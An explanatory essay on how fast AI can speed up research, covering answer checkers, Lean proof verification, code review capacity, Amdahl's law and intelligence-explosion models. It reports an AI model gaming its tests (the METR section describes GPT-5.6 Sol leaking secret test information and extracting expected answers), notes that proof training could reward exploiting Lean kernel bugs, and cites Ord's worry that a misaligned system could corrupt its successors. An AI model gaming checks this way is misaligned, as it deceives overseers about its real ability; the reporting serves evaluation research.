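In general,

share of accepted answers that are right = p / (p + f × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of attempts that are right, and f is the share of wrong attempts that the checker passes. On harder problems p is smaller, so f has to be smaller too if the attempts that pass are to be as reliable. If only one attempt in 10,000 is right, about half the attempts that pass even the strictest checker in the table will be wrong.

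A weak checker can still be useful as a first filter. If one answer in 100 is right and an expert needs an hour to judge each, finding a right answer takes the expert 100 hours on average. With a checker that passes all the right answers and only 5 percent of the wrong ones, it takes about six hours.

### Cheap checks and expensive ones

The cost of a check varies enormously between kinds of work. The times below are rough:

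| Work | Usual check | Time needed | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | a proof assistant | seconds to hours | a proof of the wrong statement |
| Code | automatic tests | seconds to hours | faults that no test covers |
| Laboratory claim | repeating the experiment | weeks to months | a flaw in the shared method |
| Theory | testing new predictions | often years | a rival theory that predicts the same |
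| Research direction | seeing what it leads to | years to decades | a better direction that nobody tried |

A proof in ordinary mathematical prose takes much more work to check than a formal one. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians set AI systems ten research-level problems in a challenge called First Proof. Scientific American reported that when the results came out nine days later, it was still too soon to say conclusively how many AI had solved without human help. For the second round, according to Nature, a jury of anonymous specialists graded the answers of four AI systems. Grading by specialists is feasible for ten problems, but much harder for a release like OpenAI's in October, which had hundreds of manuscripts.

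Tests can check code in minutes, but they cover only what their authors thought of. In SWE-bench, a well-known benchmark, models try to fix faults in real open-source programs. Reed (2026) notes in *The Goodhart Singularity* that the programs' maintainers would reject almost half of the fixes that automatic graders accept.

Theories can take years or decades to check. Astronomers measured the bending of starlight that general relativity predicts in 1919, four years after Einstein completed the theory, but physicists didn't detect gravitational waves, which it also predicts, until 2015. Research directions are even harder to judge, because a question can have a checkable answer and still not be worth asking. The mathematician Lauren Williams gave The Washington Post the example of a geologist who asks for the average colour of a rock on Earth.

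### How Lean checks a proof

Programming languages sort values into types, such as "whole number" or "text", and reject a program that uses the wrong type. Lean applies this idea to mathematics. Each statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a value of that type. To prove "if A, then B", for example, an author writes a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.

People rarely write these objects out in full. They write short commands, such as one that starts a proof by induction, and Lean expands them into a complete proof object. A small program called the kernel then checks that the types fit at every step. The kernel checks only the finished object, so it doesn't matter whether a professor wrote the commands or a language model guessed them.

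An author can also write "sorry" where a proof is missing, or add a new axiom, so anyone who relies on Lean has to rule these out. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean. A solution counts as correct only if the kernel accepts it and it uses no forbidden axioms.

Such a strict check makes a system useful even if it rarely succeeds. AlphaProof Nexus, the Google DeepMind system, attempted 353 Erdős problems and solved nine, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*. If it had submitted one wrong proof for each of the other 344, a checker that passed 5 percent of wrong proofs would have accepted about 17 false solutions along with the nine real ones.

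Lean also helps the system find proofs, because the model uses Lean's error messages in its next attempt. The simplest version of AlphaProof Nexus, a language model with this feedback, could also prove all nine results, although it cost more to run on the hardest ones.

### Proving the wrong statement

The kernel can't check whether a statement in Lean means what mathematicians intended. For instance, Lean's subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. An author who forgets this could turn a deep conjecture into an obviously false statement, which an agent could then disprove in one line without resolving the conjecture.

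Such mistakes are common even among experts. Contributors to Formal Conjectures have fixed 291 wrong statements, about one for every 26 in the collection. At least 83 percent were mistranslations of a problem whose original wording was clear. In other cases, the original left out a condition that specialists took for granted, or was itself wrong. When people tried to write Erdős problem 978 in Lean, they found that it needed several extra conditions, so mathematicians reworded it. Google DeepMind runs automatic provers on the collection, and the proofs and disproofs they find mainly expose wrong statements.

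The same difficulty affects the 2,616 solutions the website Left to Solve reported in November 2026, four days after its launch. The site lists over 60,000 problems, according to Kommersant's *Во Франции запустили сайт Left to Solve*, and checks submissions with Lean. Tom's Guide reports that the site has separate categories for proofs awaiting review, results that were already known and solutions to wrongly stated problems. IBTimes UK's *Teenager Builds AI Maths Platform Between Classes* (2026) therefore warns against reading the total as thousands of confirmed breakthroughs.

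Lean doesn't measure importance either. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tracks 68 especially interesting and difficult Erdős problems. People and AI systems together have solved 17 of them since August 2026, and each solution probably matters more than a typical result about an obscure number sequence.

One precaution is to settle a theorem's statement before anyone looks for a proof. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) recommends "challenge files" that state a theorem and leave the proof blank, though he warns that the statement could still be wrong. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a statement that was already in Formal Conjectures, with only technical changes such as notation, so OpenAI couldn't have adjusted the statement to suit its proof.

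The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two within a week, either of which could let a malicious program get any statement accepted, even a false one. Patrick Hulin found one of them with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). That bug didn't affect the recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs, but according to the notes for *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the other one did. An independent checker called nanoda didn't share this second bug, but it had a different one, and an attacker could have written a single proof that exploited both.

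Lean's manual, in *Validating a Lean Proof*, distinguishes honest attempts, which need protection only against mistakes, from attempts to mislead. Honest authors are unlikely to trigger by accident a bug that makes Lean accept an invalid proof. But training that rewards a model whenever Lean accepts its proof could also reward it for exploiting such a bug, so AI-written proofs need the stricter procedure meant for attempts to mislead.

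### When a model games the test

Automatic scores are easier to exploit outside mathematics. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

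METR normally counts attempts that involved cheating as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, but the interval was wide, from 13 to 11,400 hours, because little data remained on the longest tasks.

METR considers none of these figures robust. The model's behaviour was the same in all three calculations, so the choice of scoring rule alone changed the result by a factor of more than 20. Any cheating that METR missed would have counted as success under every rule. To judge the model's ability, METR instead used other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

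### Good engineering, rejected papers

Most research cannot be scored automatically, so Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, asked people who had already spent months on a question to judge an agent's answer to it. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when new data differs from what a model for tables of data expects. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 of model use and access to chips for experiments.

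The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and people stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The researchers who wrote the original papers still rejected both results, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours and left more than half of their model budget unspent.

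Another run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The experiments were real and the code ran, so a check for cheating or broken software would have passed work that the experts considered poor.

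Ordinary peer review is a less dependable check. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. They disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been run again. A company can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that are accepted.

### More code than people can review

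Checking can also fall behind because there aren't enough people to do it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect.

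The company reached the target after ten months. The average active developer made 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. The more cautious estimate by He and colleagues, which removes changes that affected everybody in a given month, attributes a 1.46-fold increase to AI. Reviewers didn't keep up:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
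| People reviewing (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89 percent | 68 percent |
| Share with a written human comment | about 39 percent | about 21 percent |
| Share with an automated review | about 19 percent | about 84 percent |

The number of pull requests tripled, and the share that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 32 percent. People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

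The company saw no sudden drop in quality. Developers later reversed about the same share of changes as before, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. This may mean much of the earlier human review was unnecessary or that automated review is a good substitute. But He and colleagues caution that these short-term measures miss many defects and don't show whether the code will be hard to maintain.

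Open-source AI projects show a similar decline in review where automation is heaviest. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 code repositories. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate was typically about 8 points lower for those with such traces, though this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor. Among "fleet operators", the group with the strongest signs of automation, the review rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent.

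AI-written code may also need more attention from those who do review it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code. He et al. found no extra rounds at their company, but AI-written changes took about 20 percent longer from first human review to approval.

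### Can AI do the checking?

If people are the bottleneck, AI could take over the checking too. Checking is often easier than producing. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes most people a while, but anyone can confirm in seconds that 89 × 97 works. AI already does some of this work. Anthropic's agents wrote out a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean that nobody has to take on trust. Automatic provers expose wrong statements, and a language model helped find a bug in Lean itself.

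The evidence on judging open-ended research is less encouraging. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers noticed many of the same weaknesses as the human experts, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. But the reviews listed serious flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents added caveats to their papers when they should have changed the research. One outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight. Because both papers were bad, a program that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate, so the experiment couldn't show whether the AI reviewers would recognise a good paper.

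Using several AI checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. In the example with 10,000 attempts, two independent checkers that each pass 5 percent of wrong answers would together pass only 0.25 percent, and 80 percent of the answers that both accept would be right. But if 2 percent of the wrong answers contain a mistake that every copy of a model overlooks, those 198 answers get through however many copies check them. No more than about a third of the accepted answers can then be right.

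Reed objects more broadly that automated researchers shut inside a data centre couldn't tell whether they were improving at most real tasks, because success depends on how customers, voters or opponents react, and nobody can simulate that in advance. This argument is strong for business or politics but weak for mathematics, where a proof is valid whatever anyone thinks of it. In most of science, the truth of a claim doesn't depend on people's reactions either, but somebody still has to run an experiment to test it.

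### What fast and trustworthy checking requires

People can rely on an automated checker only if they know how often it is wrong. To show with 95 percent confidence that a checker passes fewer than one wrong answer in 10,000, someone would have to test it on about 30,000 varied wrong answers and see it reject them all. They would also need to test that it accepts good work. Programmers can produce tens of thousands of faulty proofs or programs by altering correct ones. Nobody has a comparable collection of failed theories, so it will be much harder to measure how often an AI reviewer of theories is wrong.

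The system that produces the work also mustn't be able to change the standard or see the hidden answers. Ideally, the checker works differently from the producer, as the kernel does, so that they don't miss the same errors.

Automated checking lets people concentrate on the parts that need judgement. To trust Anthropic's November proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a mathematician has to read the statement and the definitions it depends on, but can leave checking the 1.9 million lines of proof to Lean. Similarly, He and colleagues recommend that software companies decide in advance which changes may skip human review and keep track of the code that people no longer look at.

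Experts can also save time by inspecting a random sample of results. If they pick 300 accepted results at random and find no errors, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of all accepted results are wrong, whether there are 10,000 or a million. This is good enough for a catalogue of minor theorems but not for drug or bridge designs, where a single missed error could kill people.

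## Experiments, compute and steps that must follow one another

A correct idea can take years to develop and test. A chemist who has designed a promising drug still has to make it, test it on cells, animals and people, and wait for each result. Faster thinking shortens only the thinking part of research, so the total gain depends on how long the other parts take and whether more thinking can replace some of them.

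### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors help less than one might expect when part of a program has to run one step after another. If a share p of the work becomes N times as fast and the rest stays the same,

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / N)

Suppose the work that takes up 90 percent of a research project's time can be sped up. If that work goes ten times as fast, the whole project goes 5.3 times as fast. If it goes a hundred times as fast, the project goes 9.2 times as fast. Speeding it up further can't make the project more than ten times as fast, because the remaining tenth takes as long as before. Halving the slow part to 5 percent would raise that limit to 20 times.

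Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, uses this law to explain a well-known forecast. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagined a "country of geniuses" in a data centre, which Liang takes to mean a century of progress in biology within five to ten years. Liang assumes, without measuring it, that about 90 percent of scientific labour is routine work, such as screening compounds and analysing data, and that the other 10 percent is insight. Agents can divide up the routine work but not the insight, because each breakthrough depends on understanding the one before. The speedup is then at most tenfold, so a century of biology takes at least ten years. To finish in five, the routine share would have to be at least 95 percent.

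The premise that insight can't speed up is doubtful. Amdahl's law is about adding parallel processors, but a faster processor speeds up the sequential steps too. Liang grants this, writing that a system thinking 100 times as fast as a person could get through a year of sequential insight in a few days. Current models don't work that fast on hard tasks, but if one did, the ceiling of ten would disappear. Liang's model also assumes that a person must settle every decision the AI can't predict. An AI that learned during a task would need less and less help, and Liang considers this the most likely way for the model to fail.

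The other half of the premise, that routine work speeds up easily, may be the weaker one. Much routine work in biology consists of waiting for cells to grow or animals to age, and Liang's model leaves out these waits. Suppose thinking of all kinds takes half the time in a biology project and waiting for experiments takes the other half. If thinking became 100 times as fast, the project would go only about twice as fast. If laboratories also ran the experiments four times as fast, it would go about 7.7 times as fast. On these figures, a tenfold speedup depends mainly on how much faster laboratories can run experiments.

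Amdahl's law describes how soon one project finishes, but productivity also depends on how many projects run at once. In 1988, John Gustafson made the related point that people who get more computer processors tend to take on bigger problems. A drug company with 100 times as many good candidates, and enough laboratories and patients to test them, could run 100 times as many trials. Each trial would take as long as before, but once the first ones finished, results would arrive 100 times as often. Waiting reduces output much more when researchers can't choose the next experiment until they have seen the results of the last one.

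### Amodei's five limits

Amodei himself doesn't expect intelligence to overcome every obstacle quickly. He borrows an idea from economics, that adding more of one input helps little when another is scarce. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) reproduces his example of an air force, which gains little from hiring pilots if it has run out of planes. He asks what plays the part of the planes when intelligence is plentiful, and lists five things:

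- The outside world has its own pace. Cells divide and machines run at speeds that thinking doesn't change.
- Some questions need data that nobody has. Physicists can't choose between two theories that differ only at energies no accelerator has reached.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very capable mind can't predict them far ahead.
- People impose limits through laws, through habits and by refusing to take part.
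- Physical laws set limits that nothing can break.

Amodei argues that most of these limits weaken with time and that only the laws of physics are absolute. The limits may hold back an AI system at first, but it can then look for ways round them, for example by inventing a test on cultured cells to replace one on live animals, or by designing an instrument to collect the missing data. He also rejects the view that better-than-human intelligence would add very little, because he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very smart people would solve much sooner.

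It's plausible that AI systems would find ways around these limits, but that doesn't tell us how quickly. Researchers have to validate a new kind of test against the old kind before relying on it, which means running the old experiments too. If each way around a limit takes ten years to establish, research in the first decade will go little faster than the limits allow.

### How far thought can replace experiments

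Amdahl's law takes the amount of slow work as given. Economists use a more general formula with an elasticity of substitution, σ, that measures how easily one input replaces another. Let T be the amount of thinking and E the number of experiments, both equal to 1 today and equally important:

output = (0.5 × T^ρ + 0.5 × E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

When σ is exactly 1, ρ is zero and the formula turns into √(T × E). With experiments held fixed, more thinking gives these outputs:

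| Amount of thinking | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 million times | 2.0 | 1,000 | 250,000 |

If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and output has a ceiling. At 0.5 the formula is the same as Amdahl's law, with T as the speed of thinking, and the ceiling is 2. The ceiling rises as σ approaches 1. At 0.9 it is 512, and a hundredfold increase in thinking multiplies output by 7.5. Two people who agree that experiments limit research could therefore expect very different results from AI if they assume different values of σ.

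### Compute as the laboratory of AI research

AI research is a good field for estimating σ, because AI companies pay for both the researchers and the chips that run their experiments. Researchers test a new training method by training models with it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model.

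Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If compute replaces researchers easily, a company should buy much more compute per employee when compute becomes cheap relative to wages. In their model,

ln(compute per researcher) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + a constant

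They estimated σ at 2.58, which means a 1 percent rise in wages relative to the price of compute was associated with about 2.6 percent more compute per researcher. On this estimate, compute and researchers are strong substitutes, and a shortage of compute wouldn't stop AI researchers from speeding up their own field.

Their other specification gives the opposite answer. It counts only experiments near the size of the largest models, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a big one. If compute becomes ten times cheaper while the largest models come to need a thousand times as much of it, an experiment near that size costs a hundred times more. Companies kept paying for such experiments even as their cost rose faster than wages, which suggests that researchers couldn't do without them. The estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically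 indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The data don't show which of the two estimates is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company for one year, and some of the wages come from job advertisements. Whitfill and Wu also had no record of how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true fraction was different but constant, the estimates wouldn't be affected, but if it changed over time, both could be wrong. The second estimate is especially vulnerable, because a constant fraction implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

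Later papers mostly use values of σ below 1. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that models of AI-driven growth use values between 0.5 and 0.67, and he starts from 0.61 himself. But those values are based on how machines and workers replace each other in the whole economy, which may be a poor guide to an AI laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a more direct test, in which a company gives its teams random amounts of staff and compute and compares their progress. That would be expensive, so they also propose asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Until somebody publishes such results, any value of σ for AI research is close to a guess.

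### Ideas that get harder to find

Even a field with plenty of experiments may get less and less from each extra researcher. The usual equation for this comes from a 1995 model by Charles Jones, who is not the Jones of the burden of knowledge:

new technology per year = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the level of technology, R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is the duplication penalty, which also measures wasted effort in groups of agents. Ord (2026) calls this loss the "stepping-on-toes effect" in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The term β covers "fishing out", which means that people find the easy ideas first and the rest are harder to find.

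Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ × R^λ / A^β. Suppose λ and β are both 0.5, and AI raises research effort a hundredfold and keeps it there. The growth rate jumps tenfold, then declines as the remaining ideas get harder to find, returning to its original level once technology is 100 times as advanced. A single large increase in research effort would produce a long burst of progress, but sustaining fast growth would require research effort to keep increasing.

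The duplication penalty applies mainly to additional copies. A single researcher who thinks a hundred times as fast doesn't repeat anyone else's work, but spends a much larger share of the time waiting for experiments. A single figure for research effort therefore doesn't show that faster AI and more copies of AI face different limits.

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find concerns computer chips. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. It also found that research effort in other industries had risen a great deal while the results per researcher had fallen.

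Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". After about 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so the latest doubling added far more than the first. An 18-fold rise in effort is a little over four doublings, while density doubled about 25 times, or about six times for each doubling of effort. This implies that β in the equation is roughly a sixth of λ, meaning that chip research did get harder, but slowly compared with how fast chips improved.

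More recent work disputes the general finding. According to EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, Teresa Fort and colleagues studied more than four decades of data on US companies and found that companies get, if anything, more ideas per dollar of research than they used to, and turn ideas into growth about as well as before. Fort and colleagues trace the slow growth to trends that affect all companies alike, and EIG suggests slower spread of ideas between companies, an ageing population and regulation as possible causes. Fort and colleagues measure ideas with patents, a proxy with the same weaknesses as counts of papers. If they are right, AI researchers would be less short of ideas than Bloom and colleagues imply, but additional ideas might do less for the economy.

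### AI that improves AI

The equation changes when the researchers are themselves a product of the research. Suppose A measures how efficiently AI runs, so that doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers the same chips can support. Research effort then grows in step with A, and

new technology per year = a constant × A^(1 + λ − β)

If λ/β is above 1, each improvement adds more research effort than the next improvement needs, and growth speeds up by itself. If it is below 1, growth slows down. In Tadepalli's comparison of earlier studies of software, central estimates of λ/β range from 0.8 for computer chess to 4. The estimate for language models is 1.9, one of the higher values.

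This result assumes that the new researchers have enough compute. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1 and compute stays fixed, adding AI researchers eventually makes almost no difference. Growth could then accelerate only if ideas became easier to find as technology advanced. They think this is unlikely, because a constant number of human researchers could then also have set off an explosion.

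Tadepalli objects to measuring researchers as a single quantity. Under the standard model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit overall progress, whereas improving capability alone spreads a fixed amount of compute across more tasks.

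AI progress can accelerate without more compute or staff only if both pass a test. For each, Tadepalli calculates a return, and a value above 1 means that a doubling of research effort yields enough improvement to pay for the next doubling:

| | Estimate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Return on efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Return on capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |

The estimate for efficiency is its growth rate divided by that of research staff. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and staff about 2.4-fold. For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. He estimates that with each doubling of the horizon, AI takes over about 60 percent of the research work that people still had to do.

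Tadepalli then drew random values for the uncertain inputs 200,000 times. Both returns were above 1 in 49 percent of the draws. He warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion, since the inputs are noisy and come from past AI development. He puts more trust in the finding that efficiency had the weaker return in 80 percent of draws. The model also leaves out the compute that experiments need. If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right, both returns could be above 1 and AI research could still stall because there isn't enough compute for experiments.

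Cunningham and colleagues study the same question using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Past data suggest that a one-point rise takes about 15 percent more effective compute, and that a 1 percent increase in research effort makes algorithms about 1 percent more efficient. For progress to keep accelerating on its own, a one-point rise therefore has to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reports of their own productivity that the actual figure has been around 9 percent since coding agents appeared. That is below the threshold, but it seems to be rising, and they don't rule out that it will reach 15 percent soon.

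They also describe ways an acceleration could be real but limited. AI may improve only some of the algorithms that training depends on. If two necessary processes each use half the compute and AI improves one until it needs almost no compute, the total falls by about half and can't fall much further unless the other process improves too, as in Amdahl's law. Or AI may get rapidly better at tasks with a quick automatic check, including much of AI research, without getting much better at the tasks that matter to the rest of the economy.

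Both calculations put the feedback loop fairly near the threshold, but their errors are large enough that the loop could be on either side. They also hold compute fixed, while the total supply of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If the loop is below the threshold, AI progress can still be fast, but it will depend on that growth. The loop can also help fund the growth, because better models bring in revenue and investment that companies spend on more compute.

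### The time each round takes

AI systems improve in steps, although the equations treat improvement as continuous. Researchers have to design, train and test a new model before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of such a round the generation time, and proves that capability can become infinite at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. Nobody expects a literal infinity, but the proof shows that the most explosive forecasts depend on the generation time shrinking in this way. If a round always takes at least a month, there are at most twelve rounds a year, and each adds a finite amount however clever the researchers are.

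In the speed explosion that Chalmers described, the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. If no doubling can take less than a month, because making new chips takes time, the machines reach that limit after five doublings, and from then on their speed doubles once a month. This is ordinary exponential growth, which never reaches a singularity but still multiplies speed by about 4,000 every year.

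The time needed for one round of improvement varies widely. Researchers can change the instructions and tools around a model in an afternoon, but training a large new model takes weeks or months, and building a chip factory takes years. The quickest kinds of improvement may also have the least room for further gains. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code, which can improve by at most a factor of two if it already uses half of a chip's capacity.

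### Five fields compared

| Field | Slowest step | Does running more at once help? | Can thought replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | results that build on one another | partly | it is already thought |
| Software | long tests and users' reactions | yes | partly |
| AI research | training large models | yes, with enough chips | partly, through small experiments |
| Drug discovery | trials in people | yes, with enough patients | little so far |
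| Social science | effects on people's lives | only where trials are possible | little |

Mathematics comes closest to being limited by thinking alone. Even its steps don't always have to be done in order, because a mathematician can assume a lemma and work out what follows before anyone has proved it. Software development is similar as long as a computer can run the tests, but developers still have to wait to learn whether people want the product.

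AI research lies in the middle. Its experiments need no cells or volunteers, and an AI agent can start one with a command. But the largest experiments occupy thousands of chips for weeks, and chips that are running agents can't be used for experiments.

Drug development shows how little a single project can gain from faster thinking. Suppose it takes three years to find a drug, six to run its trials and one to get it approved. If AI cut the first three years to nothing, the drug would arrive in seven years instead of ten, which is only 1.4 times as fast. AI could do more by choosing better drugs to test. If one drug in five passed its trials instead of one in ten, the same number of trials would yield twice as many drugs, even though none arrived sooner.

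Social scientists often face longer waits and can run fewer trials. Researchers testing whether a preschool programme raises adult earnings have to wait until the children grow up. They can't create financial crises to study the causes, and the few in the historical record differ in many ways. People may also change their behaviour once they hear a prediction about it. But much of social science consists of analysing existing records, which AI can speed up about as much as it speeds up programming.

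### Ways round the slow steps

Choosing experiments better is the most general way to ease these limits. Suppose one of 1,000 blood samples contains a virus. Testing the samples one at a time takes about 500 tests on average. A laboratory can instead number the samples in binary, which takes ten digits, and make one mixture for each digit position, combining all the samples with a 1 in that position. Reading each positive result as a 1 and each negative result as a 0 gives the number of the infected sample. This takes only ten tests, and the laboratory can run them all at once. No design can guarantee finding the sample with fewer than ten, because a yes-or-no test can't be guaranteed to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities.

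In AI research, the equivalent is learning from small models. Whitfill and Wu point out that if researchers can reliably predict a large model's behaviour from experiments a thousandth of its size, they can run a thousand times as many useful experiments on the same chips. Researchers already do this to some extent. It would loosen the limit on automated research only if AI became better than people at such predictions. Even then, some abilities may appear only in large models.

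Cheap labour and equipment can also save time when each step depends on the result of the one before. Three yes-or-no experiments in sequence normally take three rounds. A laboratory could instead run the first experiment, both possible versions of the second and all four versions of the third at the same time. It would run seven experiments instead of three, but have the answer after one round. The number of experiments roughly doubles with each added step, so ten steps would need 1,023. The method works only if researchers can list the possible outcomes in advance.

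Simulation replaces an experiment with a calculation. It works best where people know the governing laws well, as when engineers test a wing on a computer before building it. A program can also learn to predict results from past measurements. AlphaFold learned to predict protein shapes from many thousands that biologists had worked out in laboratories over decades. Nobody has comparable data on how a new drug affects a whole human body over several years, so researchers would have to collect that data before they could simulate the result.

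Robotic laboratories could collect experimental data faster. A robot can work day and night, and a company can build many of them. Robots also record failed experiments, which people often leave out of their papers. But they can't make cells divide faster, and a trial that follows patients for five years still takes five years. Robots could greatly raise output in research limited by people's time, but when the process being studied is slow, they mainly allow more experiments to run at once.

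These methods suggest that σ isn't fixed. Each new one lets thought replace some experiments that it couldn't before, which supports Amodei's view that limits loosen over time. The methods also fit the sceptics' view of the first few years, because most of them need equipment or data that somebody still has to produce at the old pace.

### Slowing down on purpose

People may also choose to slow AI research. Ord thinks self-improving AI could outpace both safety research and society's ability to respond, and that one misaligned system could deliberately corrupt its successors. He lists restrictions that companies or governments could adopt: close monitoring, meaningful human control, monthly limits on capability gains, compulsory pauses at set levels of capability, and bans on some methods of self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues expect that politics and regulation could substantially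 slow the use of AI, even after the technical conditions for acceleration hold.

Such rules would directly lengthen the generation time. If regulators required a three-month review before a new model could help to build its successor, there would be at most four rounds a year, however quickly AI did the rest. A company that adopted the rule alone would slow only itself, so a lasting slowdown would need agreement between companies and probably between countries. During a review, people could still use existing models to work on proofs, drugs or software, and research output could keep rising as companies ran more copies of them.

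## What AI has done for research output so far

AI companies hold some of the most detailed records of AI's effect on research, because their staff use agents heavily and their computers log much of the work. In 2026, OpenAI published two accounts of how its researchers use AI, and METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic. Other researchers have studied software and scientific papers more widely. By these measurements, AI use has grown enormously, the amount people write and build with AI has grown less, and the results that other people can use have grown least.

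### How much work the agents do

In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Until June, agents across the research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of agents a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and one in ten used more than $7,000.

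Researchers' use of AI kept growing quickly. By October, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and the 90th percentile was $23,000, according to OpenAI's November report *Research acceleration*. At that rate, the median researcher would use $600,000 of AI over 250 working days, though OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower.

Infobae reports that agents ran for 5.7 workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. This figure isn't directly comparable with August's 3.1, because calendar days include days when people don't work. It amounts to about 40 agent workdays a week, or 8 for each day of a five-day working week. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth ran at least 16, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских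 задач* (2026).

All these figures measure effort, and OpenAI collected them itself. An agent that spends eight hours pursuing a mistake counts as much as one that finds a better training method. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports a 124-fold rise since December in "output" for the typical research employee. The number appears in an account of how much staff use agents, so it probably counts the text agents write, and it doesn't mean that OpenAI's researchers make 124 times as many discoveries.

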